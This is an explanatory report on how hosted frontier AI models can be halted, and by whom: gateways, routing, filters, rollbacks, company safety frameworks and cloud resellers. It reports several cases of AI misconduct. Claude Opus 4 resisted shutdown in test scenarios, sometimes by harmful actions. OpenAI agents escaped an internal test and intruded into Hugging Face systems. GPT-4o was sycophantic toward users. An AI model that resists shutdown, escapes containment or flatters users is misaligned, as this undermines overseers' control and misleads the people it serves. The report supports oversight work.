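# Where a hosted frontier AI model can be halted, and who controls each point

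## How a hosted model runs and what halting it means

Frontier AI models are the most capable ones of their time. A hosted model runs on servers that its users do not control, and they reach it over a network. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all work this way. The model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how it turns an input into an output. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can do it.

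A hosted model can be stopped because its weights sit on somebody's servers, but it is less obvious who can stop it and what exactly would stop. A request to a frontier model usually crosses equipment belonging to several companies, and each of them can interrupt it in its own way. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic, which develops Claude, switched off two models for all its customers to obey a government directive about foreign nationals. People often call the power to stop a model a "kill switch". The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the phrase makes stopping sound like one mechanical act, when it also depends on who may order the stop and on what evidence.

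A halting point is any place in the chain from user to chip where a party can stop some or all use of a model. The scope of a halt is the set of users, requests, models, places or copies it affects.

### The path of a request

When an engineer types a question into an app at work, the app sends the text to an endpoint, which is a network address together with the name of a model. A service first checks who is asking and whether the account may use that model. The developer runs this check for its own apps and programming interface (its first-party service), but a large customer may run it instead. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Anthropic Claude apps gateway for AWS for enterprise workloads* (2026), a setup guide, describes a gateway that passes sign-in to the customer's existing identity provider and then limits which models each group of staff may call. An employer with such a gateway can cut off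 its own staff's access to a model without anyone else's approval.

A gateway is the software that receives requests and passes them to the machines behind it. In *Lodestar* (2026), it sits between the clients and a pool of engines that run the model, each on its own chips. It chooses an engine for each request partly by checking which one still has the beginning of the same text in memory. Some systems also have a router that works earlier and selects the model or company. *CEMA-Router* (2026) separates the two jobs, with model routing happening before execution and serving systems taking over once a request reaches a particular endpoint. This matters for halting a model because a router that can choose between models can also send requests to a different model, or to the same model at another host, when one stops responding. This rerouting is called a fallback, and it can be automatic or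 done by hand.

The developer usually runs the gateway for its first-party service. A cloud platform (a cloud company's service that sells models from several developers) runs its own gateway. A distributor (a company that offers a model through its product without running the weights) may also run one.

Routing can fail even when the weights and chips have no faults. InfoQ (2025), citing Anthropic's account, reported that a routing error in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to the company's Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

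Around this point, though the order differs between services, the developer or the cloud platform runs safety filters on the request. These are often smaller models that sort requests by subject. Perez recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent questions involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The next component is the inference server, a machine whose chips hold the model's weights in memory. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) divides the server's software into a serving system, which manages endpoints, schedules work and returns responses, and an underlying execution engine, which does the mathematics. The engine produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a full pass through all the model's layers for each token. Either the developer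 or a cloud company operates these servers. One serving engine may run many models, so an operator who stopped it everywhere would halt every model that depends on it. Alibaba's engine supports about a hundred models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, according to *RTP-LLM* (2026).

The software depends on chips, a building and a power supply. The chips may belong to the developer, a cloud company or a firm that leases them out. A cloud company or a specialist data center operator typically runs the building, and a utility supplies most of the electricity. None of these organizations needs to know anything about a particular model to stop it.

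### Series and parallel

A route is one complete path by which requests reach a running copy of the model. It works only while every stage along it works, so stopping any one stage stops the route. Stopping one route does not affect the others.

Here is an invented model with three routes.

```
         APP                 GATEWAY          SERVERS          BUILDING

Route A  developer's app --> developer's  --> developer's  --> center 1
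Route B  customer's app  --> cloud X's    --> cloud X's    --> center 2
Route C  coding tool     --> cloud Y's    --> cloud Y's    --> center 3
```

If cloud X turns off the model at its gateway, route B stops working, though X's servers still hold the weights and draw power. Routes A and C keep running and may get more traffic, because customers of X can open the developer's app or set up a fallback to Y. A halt on one route can therefore shift use to the others without reducing total use much.

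To stop the model entirely, someone must turn off at least one stage on every route. With the routes as drawn, that takes three switches under three companies. If the coding tool bought its access from X instead of Y, two would be enough, since one switch at X's gateway would stop both B and C. Turning off the coding tool would leave route B running. It helps a lot to know before an emergency which stages the routes share, but a distributor's customers may not know which cloud the product runs on.

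Anthropic's Claude has parallel routes. It runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and customers can reach it directly or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This diversity makes the service more resilient, as the company says, but it also makes a full halt harder. The repairs after the 2025 routing error are a small sign of this difficulty. FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, dates the completed fix to 16 September on Google's platform and 18 September on Amazon's. A team would presumably halt a model faster than it would repair one, but the two-day gap shows that a change to one model does not necessarily reach all its routes at once.

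### Kinds of halt

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed that AI companies prepare a range of measures for models already in use, with emergency shutdown as one case among them. The idea has since reached Congress. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill and not a law, borrows the phrase and lists graduated steps that begin with throttling, which slows use of a model without ending it. Beyond throttling, the main kinds of halt run roughly from narrow to wide:

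1. Suspend an account. One user or customer loses access and everyone else continues. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documents of four large vendors and found that Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling, then suspension, then termination. A Chinese technical document of 2024 is more exact, Perez notes: it calls for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times running or five times in a day.

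2. Refuse a class of request. Everybody keeps the model, but the filters turn away a subject or a pattern of use. This is only as good as the filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges both that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad and that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably not possible yet.

3. Withdraw a model. The named model becomes unavailable to all its users. In ordinary retirements vendors give notice; OpenAI, for instance, emails customers and allows a transition period, according to Ansari.

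4. Unload the weights. An operator clears them from the memory of the chips, and that server cannot answer under any model name until somebody loads them again.

5. Cut the power. Everything that depends on that supply stops, including other models and other companies' work.

The order is rough because scope also depends on where the model is halted. Unloading the weights from one server has a much smaller effect than withdrawing the model worldwide. A model's name also doesn't reliably show what the chips are running. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", with strong safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos restricted to approved organizations. If the company withdrew only Fable 5.2, the same model would still serve Mythos customers.

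Cutting the power looks like the surest of the five. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward in technical terms if the AI systems are contained to data centers. That is a major condition, because somebody must first know which data centers hold them. Perez warns that power cuts may also corrupt the logs investigators need afterwards.

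Deleting the weights differs from all five. A halt ends use but leaves the weights in storage, so the operator can start the model again. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore return after their withdrawal, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access began returning on 1 July. Deletion rules out a restart only if every copy is deleted, including any the developer can't reach. The US House of Representatives bill would require a company that received a stop order to preserve the weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how the system ran). This protects evidence and lets a mistaken stop be undone. But a thief could steal the stored weights or a later owner could restart the model, so storage security matters even after a successful halt.

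### Four senses of control

"Who controls the model?" can have four different answers at the same halting point.

A person has the technical ability to halt a model if they have the password, console or circuit breaker needed to stop its use. An engineer may have this ability without the right to use it. A contractual right comes from an agreement that allows one company to suspend or end another's access. Ansari points to a Google Cloud addendum with special consent and revocation procedures for designated models, including Claude Fable and Mythos. Legal authority comes from a statute, a regulator's powers or a court, and its holder often has no access to any server.

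The remaining form of control is the practical power to make another party act. A developer that rents machines cannot physically shut them down itself, but it can arrange for someone on site to do so. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that large users of cloud computing set up a direct line to the cloud operators, who could shut down the hardware at the developer's request. Whether anyone answers at night depends on staffing, which a contract clause cannot guarantee. The June 2026 directive also relied on another party to act, since the government claimed the authority but Anthropic had the technical control.

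People often have the technical capacity to halt a system without clear authority to use it, or the authority without the capacity. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked somebody with clear legal or institutional authority, while physical harms and harms from systems that act on their own mostly lacked the technical capacity. The incidents include vehicles, robots and deepfakes, so the 80% is not an estimate for hosted models. But hosted models seem likely to resemble the informational cases, in that a technical means of halting them nearly always exists and the dispute is over who may use it.

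### How long a halt takes

Halt time runs from the first sign of a problem to the end of the use in question. For a single route it is a sum:

halt time = detection + decision + instruction + propagation + completion of running work

Detection lasts until someone who can act, or alert those who can, recognizes the problem. Decision involves diagnosing the problem and agreeing on what to stop. Instruction is getting the order to whoever controls the switch, and propagation is getting the change to every machine on the route. Completion is the time that work already under way takes to end.

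Google's cloud outage of June 2025 provides real timings for several of these steps, though for ordinary software. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the company's incident report, and TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* gives the same timings. Staff were triaging the problem within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. A "red button" to disable the faulty path was ready at about 25 minutes and was fully rolled out within 40. Propagation alone therefore took up to about 15 minutes, for a company changing its own software on its own machines. When steps overlap, adding up their times overstates the total. In this case, engineers began preparing the button around the time they found the cause.

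A crash gets noticed quickly, but harmful use of a model may look like normal traffic, and the people who see the harm may work somewhere else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models connected to tools so that they can take actions) escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A delay of four days would be much larger than any other term in the formula.

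Companies can at least measure in advance how quickly a change spreads. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which Perez also examines, asks teams to describe how they can turn features off and how long each change takes to reach all endpoints.

The engine generates an answer token by token, so an operator can cut the answer off partway or let it finish. For a chat reply the difference may be seconds, but an agent may be hours into a task. Even an abrupt cut leaves the agent's own program running on another server, and Perez points out that this program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Halting the model also doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent.

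With several routes, detection and decision happen once, and the remaining steps run on all routes at the same time. The time from the decision to a full halt is therefore the time the slowest route takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer in the drawing takes 40 minutes to detect a problem and 20 to decide on a full halt. All figures below are in minutes.

| Route | Instruction | Propagation | Running work | Time after decision | Total halt time |
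|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer's app | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 76 |
| B, through cloud X | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 105 |
| C, coding tool through cloud Y | 30 | 30 | 120 | 180 | 240 |

The full halt takes four hours. If route A carried 70% of requests, most use would end after 76 minutes (unless those users moved to B or C), but the model would still be running somewhere for nearly three more hours. Halting route A instantly would not shorten the full halt. Cutting off the coding tool's running tasks instead of letting them finish would halt route C 60 minutes after the decision and reduce the full halt to two hours, but it would leave those tasks unfinished.

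The table also assumes that the three instructions go out at the same time. If one person has to make the calls in the order A, B, C, route C starts 16 minutes late and the total rises to 256. Calling cloud Y first avoids that delay.

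## The developer's own serving system

On its first-party service, the developer controls every stage from the sign-in check to the software on the inference servers, so it has finer control over what to halt than anyone else in the chain. It can cut off a single program, remove the model from every server it operates, or do something in between. These controls work only on requests that pass through its own systems, and some fixes have reached cloud platforms later than the first-party service.

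### Switches from the account to the weights

Each request a program sends to a model includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. If the developer revokes the key, the program's next request fails at the sign-in check. Suspending the account disables all its keys and also locks its owner out of the apps. But the suspended user may open another account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on severe risks, therefore includes checks on whether a banned user can come back with new accounts at scale.

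Some API keys belong to companies whose own products have thousands of users. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer may struggle to identify those users. If one of them misuses the model, the developer has to cut off the whole product or leave that user connected, unless the company shares data about its users.

The same control can also work as an allowlist, which cuts off everyone except named customers, such as emergency services. An allowlist isn't always safe. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers have a leaked model that is good at hacking. The developer withdraws its own model even from approved customers, because the attackers could take over those customers' accounts.

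The service checks the key on every request, so revocation can take effect almost at once. But a gateway that caches the result of an earlier check may keep accepting the key until that result expires. Finding the right account probably takes much longer than blocking it. OpenAI's framework lists time targets for its human monitoring teams among the ways to judge its safeguards, but gives no figures.

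Throttling uses a rate limit to cap how many requests an account may send in a given period. A single harmful answer can still get through, so throttling works best against harm that depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises its hourly limit, which makes autonomous agents practical where they had previously stalled a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover the agents running a destabilization campaign against a small country, and the developer restores the old limit for all but approved safety-critical customers. Someone chatting with the model would hardly notice the change, but an agent would be idle for most of each hour, which is close to a halt. The gateway usually enforces both keys and limits, so a new limit should take effect about as fast as a key revocation.

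Classifiers are the filters that refuse a class of request. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plans for them. Some classifiers read the user's request. Others read the answer as the model produces it and update their score with each token, so the service can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower, more thorough checks run afterwards and can expose misuse, but they can't recall an answer already sent.

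A classifier can almost immediately block anything it already recognizes. Blocking a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, takes longer because the company has to retrain the classifier and test it before deploying it. Anthropic planned to adjust the model's prompt in the meantime if it could not release a patch at once. OpenAI suggests using the time taken to patch a known jailbreak as a measure of how well safeguards work. Neither company gives a figure for this time in these documents.

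A system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to tell the model how to behave. Editing it changes the model's behavior without stopping any use. The main advantage is speed, since nobody has to load new weights onto a server. But because the weights stay the same, the old behavior may return if a user pushes for it. Customers of the programming interface generally write their own system prompts, and an edit to the chat app's prompt doesn't affect them.

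The developer can withdraw a model by removing its name from the gateway's routing list, which matches each model name with a pool of machines. New requests for that name then return an error or go to a fallback. Any other name that leads to the same weights keeps working, and the developer's internal tools may also keep working if they reach the model through a different gateway.

Ordinary repairs give a rough idea of how fast a developer can push a change through its own service. Anthropic's status-page notice *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) covers an outage on 21 July that affected Claude's own apps, developer console and programming interface. Staff reported at 11:19 UTC that they were investigating, at 11:28 that they had identified the problem, and at 11:47 that a fix was in place. They closed the incident at 12:07. Anthropic did not describe the fix, and a repair has to restore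 a working service, which a withdrawal does not. Still, the 19 minutes from diagnosis to fix is in the same range as the Google outage of 2025, so tens of minutes seems a fair guess for a routing change that engineers have already decided to make.

A rollback keeps the model's name but changes the weights behind it. The gateway sends requests to servers that hold an earlier version, so users still have a model to use. This makes a rollback much easier to order than a withdrawal. It requires the earlier weights and enough chips to run them, and it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. For that case, O'Brien and colleagues allow a market withdrawal to include previous versions.

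The last way to halt the model within the serving system is to unload its weights, which an operator does by ending the serving program on each machine. This also stops internal uses that a change in public routing would not stop.

Ending a program on one machine is quick, but a developer has many machines and may want to let running work finish first. Restarting the model takes longer, because each server has to read the weights, a very large file, into memory again. A developer that may want to reverse its decision within minutes has a good reason to halt the model at the routing switch and leave the weights loaded, even though the chips then sit idle.

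### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these switches within about a day of each other to address the same fault. Its new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The dates below come from OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), except for the last, which comes from a post by chief executive Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

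| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to users |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behavior fell short, and edited the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Had finished the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow |

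The full rollback took around 24 hours. Counting from Thursday, some people had the faulty version for about five days, roughly three of which passed before OpenAI detected the problem. A faster rollback would have shortened this by at most a day. The delay arguably began before the launch, when some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and the company went ahead. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Acting on the testers' doubts would have spared users all five days.

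OpenAI edited the prompt within hours of reaching its conclusion on Sunday. It credits the edit with quickly mitigating much of the harm, but it still replaced the version the next day because the prompt was only part of the fault. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A leaked copy of that message includes an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Editing the prompt could address this part of the fault directly.

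The rest of the sycophancy came from the model's weights. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A new prompt can work against a trained behavior, but removing it requires changing the model version.

A version change may be possible in less than 24 hours, since OpenAI says this one took that long to keep the service stable and avoid new problems across the deployment. The model being replaced was under heavy load. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. If the fault had been dangerous enough, OpenAI could presumably have withdrawn GPT-4o within an hour or so and left users with its other models. It chose to keep GPT-4o available throughout,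 which exposed users to the faulty version for an extra day.

So the two switches work well in sequence. The prompt edit reduces the harm on the first night, and the version change then removes the cause at a pace the servers can handle. This suits a fault that is bad on average over many conversations. It would work much less well for a model that gives out instructions for a weapon, because removing much of the harm would not be enough, and the developer would need a filter or a withdrawal on the first night.

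### From the 2023 proposal to today's safety frameworks

*Deployment Corrections* appeared in September 2023, when, by its authors' account, there was very little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model after release. O'Brien and colleagues drew much of their list of measures from an earlier paper on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues, and borrowed the surrounding procedure from incident response in cybersecurity. They sort the measures into five groups:

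1. Restrictions on users, through blocklists and allowlists.
2. Limits on frequency, which can cap prompts, calls to other software, the number of end users or the number of applications built on the model.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features. The developer can filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, end a session after a set number of prompts, or stop an agent from setting itself new goals.
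4. Restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on the model's use of outside tools.
5. Shutdown, which covers removal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and a moratorium on its return until an independent review approves it.

A developer can combine an allowlist, a withdrawal and a fallback. In one example, the company learns that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

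O'Brien and colleagues want some triggers to be automatic, for failures that happen too quickly for people to discuss them first, and others manual, for problems nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. They also want developers to agree on backups with critical customers in advance and to include the right to restrict a model in the contract. The proposal covers only models whose developer still controls access, which excludes those with public weights.

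Withdrawing a model from all users may become harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many other products depended on either. A developer whose model is part of customers' daily operations loses far more by withdrawing it, and may also lose those customers to a competitor that keeps its own model running.

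The safety frameworks that developers published in 2025 and 2026 partly support this worry. They cover the narrow measures and the decision to release a model in detail, but cover withdrawing one much less. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists account bans, automatic blocking and rate limits among its possible safeguards. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, the company commits to validating the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its internal advisers aim to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive steps possible. The same version of the framework gave safety drills a lower priority in favor of continuous attempts to break the safeguards, which find weaknesses but give staff no practice in withdrawing a model.

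OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds an incident response plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess severity, and response teams "mitigate and contain" the incident. The framework doesn't list the steps containment may involve, so it's unclear whether they include withdrawing the model.

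These rules may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after the Hugging Face intrusion and a finding that the upcoming Astra might have reached critical cybersecurity capability.

Anthropic has replaced a firm promise to pause with a more discretionary policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The February 2026 rewrite ended this arrangement, and the version in force from July has no section of that name.

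Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying deployment if it has a clear lead over all its competitors in highly capable models, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reasonable argument about the race to build new models, but a weaker reason not to promise withdrawals, since a fault in one company's model can call for a halt whatever its competitors do. The two commitments also seem aimed mainly at models awaiting release rather than models customers already use.

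Google DeepMind's wording has changed in a similar way. Under the 2025 version of its framework, if a model posed risks that the available safeguards could not adequately address, the response plan could extend to deployment itself. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers most response plans on safeguards such as monitoring, account moderation and patching jailbreaks. The company may also revise its risk assessment after release in response to incidents, and any material change to the safety case goes back for internal review. The framework doesn't specify what happens if that review goes badly.

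It's a little odd, then, that developers also count people losing the ability to reliably shut down a model among the worst things that could happen. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and OpenAI both include this in their definitions of loss of control. OpenAI has publicly explained how it would measure a model's progress towards that point, but has given much less detail on when it would shut a model down.

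### Who may give the order

OpenAI has published the clearest rules on who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes all final deployment decisions. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members, can decide without it and does not have to follow its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course.

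When a danger develops quickly, the group can use a fast track to handle a report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. The framework governs deployments, and a decision to end one presumably follows the same path, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. In its postmortem, the company didn't name the person who ordered the GPT-4o rollback.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approves relevant deployment decisions under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The officer also reviews major contracts, including those with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. The trust receives regular briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

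The governance section of Anthropic's policy does not explicitly give anyone the power to withdraw a model already in use. The officer's authority to approve "deployment decisions" could be read to include this power, and a board can normally instruct its executives anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the company also has a separate plan under California law, which covers its response to a safety incident.

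Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, and that a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members complements it. For a model already in use, the *Frontier Safety Framework* refers only to "the appropriate governance function". One critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability, which is a fair criticism on the question of who can order a halt.

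An on-call engineer is the person most likely to see a problem overnight, but the governance rules in the three companies' frameworks do not explicitly authorize that engineer to withdraw a model. Engineers evidently have authority to repair outages, since Anthropic fixed Fable 5 within half an hour in July. OpenAI has staff on call around the clock for security incidents, but it also wants several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Such approval is a sensible protection against a rogue or careless employee, though it may slow an emergency halt unless there is an exception for one.

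Other industries let many more people halt a process or product. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Andon cord, with which any worker on a Toyota production line can pause the line, and Amazon's version, which lets customer service agents pull a defective product from sale. They also cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which either the company or an independent safety board could trigger a pause after a participant fell ill. O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide how to divide the authority, but they ask for a written chain of command that still works when the top decision makers are out of reach.

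Letting more people halt a model speeds up the decision but makes mistaken halts more common, so how widely a company shares this authority should depend on how easily it can undo that kind of halt. Restoring a deleted routing entry or a rate limit takes little work, and a mistake mainly angers some customers. It would make sense to let an on-call engineer or a safety lead impose such a halt for a few hours, and to have the chief executive decide whether it continues. Destroying the weights can't be undone, so hardly anyone should be able to order it alone.

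There is also reason not to leave everything to the chief executive, who answers for the revenue that a withdrawal would cost. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to keep a model running, but it acts after hearing of a problem, and by then the first day may have passed.

### Why the weights stay

Developers regularly retire models, but they can keep the weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

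A company may stop serving a model but keep its file because storage is cheap compared with serving. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, since each one needs its own chips and upkeep. Keeping the file also lets the company bring a model back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Anthropic gives four reasons for regretting the retirement of models, and preserving the models partly addresses each one. One is that some people find a particular older model more useful or likable than its successor. Another is that researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally, so it interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without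 promising to act on them.

The remaining reason is that a model may resist being shut down. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that a model will find retirement less worrying if its weights are kept. Nobody knows yet how much this helps, but storing the weights costs little, and any effect would make a planned withdrawal somewhat safer.

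In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Anthropic might one day discover that a model has extremely dangerous abilities, in biological weapons for instance, and need to shut it down at once. He would like data centers to have sprinkler systems full of gasoline for this purpose. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights would be reckless because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy itself out, so Anthropic should break its promise to preserve them.

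He has a point about the wording, since Anthropic's commitment has no exception for dangerous models. But deleting the weights would destroy evidence and make a mistaken halt permanent, so for most withdrawals it is better to keep them under tight security. Deletion is justified only for models so dangerous that even a small chance of theft is unacceptable.

In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic intended to end standing access to weights, require authorization from more than one person, and grant access only temporarily. Such rules make it harder for a thief or a single employee to get at a withdrawn model, but they don't prevent the company's leadership from restarting one too soon. The moratorium that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would prevent that, because the model could not return until an independent review had approved it.

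## Cloud platforms that resell the model

When a customer buys Claude or GPT through a cloud platform, the cloud company always controls part of the route to the model, but it doesn't always run the model. In some offerings it runs its own copy of the weights, in accounts the model's developer can't enter. In others the developer runs the model, and the cloud company handles sign-in and billing. The two are easy to confuse because Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude both ways.

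### Who runs the model

Amazon Bedrock, where AWS offers models from many developers, is the clearest case of a cloud company running a copy of the model itself. AWS puts each developer's models in a dedicated account inside its own network. The AWS support page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* confirms that developers can't access these accounts. Anthropic's engineers therefore can't log in to Bedrock and unload Claude, even though AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller. In its 2024 terms for Bedrock customers, Anthropic disclaimed responsibility for Bedrock itself.

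In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and AWS supplies sign-in, permissions and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. A request first reaches an AWS gateway, which obtains an identity token for the customer and forwards the request to Anthropic. The chips may well be Amazon's too, because Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure for this service, but it may still run requests elsewhere for workspaces (a customer's separate project areas) created before 18 September 2026.

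Microsoft's platform, Microsoft Foundry, offers two hosting options for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as operated by Anthropic, one on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and the other on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator. The first option's label, "Hosted on Azure", is a little misleading because it suggests an arrangement like Bedrock's. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Microsoft controls just the front end for them.

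The evidence about Google is thinner. Its platform, formerly Vertex AI, is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). Sondre (2026), in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, contrasted Foundry with Bedrock and Vertex AI, where Claude runs on the cloud company's own infrastructure. In documentation quoted in the post, Anthropic promises that it will not be sent conversation data, but only for customers of those two platforms. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) reported that an error in the Vertex AI interface had sent some responses from other companies' models to the wrong customers, so Google at least runs the systems those responses pass through. Google very probably runs the copy of Claude as well, though it's less clear whether Anthropic's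 staff have any access to it.

OpenAI also sells through more than one cloud. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra became available on 3 September through ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface, Azure and Bedrock. On Bedrock, the rule about closed accounts applies to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic. Microsoft has long hosted OpenAI's models on Azure as its own service, and presumably does the same with Astra.

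| Offering | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Who handles sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS's, with exceptions for older workspaces | AWS |
| Claude on Google's platform | Probably Google | Google's | Google |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's or its suppliers' | Microsoft |
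| GPT on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |

### What each company can stop alone

The table below shows which technical controls each company likely has. Some entries come from the companies' documentation, and the rest follow from who runs which machines.

| What to halt | Cloud company runs the copy | Developer runs the service |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | Cloud company alone; developer must ask | Either alone |
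| One region | Cloud company alone; developer must ask | Either alone, with different effects |
| One model | Cloud company alone; developer must ask | Developer alone; cloud company may have to ask |
| All the developer's models | Cloud company alone; developer must ask | Either alone |

AWS can do any of the four on Bedrock by itself. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model or to Bedrock as a whole. AWS also sets the date when each model stops being available in each region. Anthropic can withhold its next model or ask AWS for a halt, but neither company describes a remote switch that would let Anthropic itself stop the copy on Bedrock.

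When the developer runs the service on a cloud platform, both companies can cut off a customer. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Anthropic can do so through the rate limits it sets, and AWS through the permissions it checks. AWS would find it harder to stop just one model, because Anthropic's documentation describes permissions for kinds of action and for workspaces, but none for particular models. To halt only Fable 5.2 there, AWS would probably have to ask Anthropic or build a new filter. Microsoft may be able to stop a single model more easily, because a Foundry customer creates a separate deployment for each one. But the customer can give a deployment any name, so Microsoft would have to look up which model it uses.

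Blocking a customer's sign-in may also leave an agent running. On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent session can continue for up to six hours without a message from the user before the customer has to authenticate again. If AWS only blocked sign-in, a session that had just started might continue for most of those six hours. Anthropic runs the session and could presumably end it immediately, so AWS would do well to call Anthropic even when it can cut off access itself.

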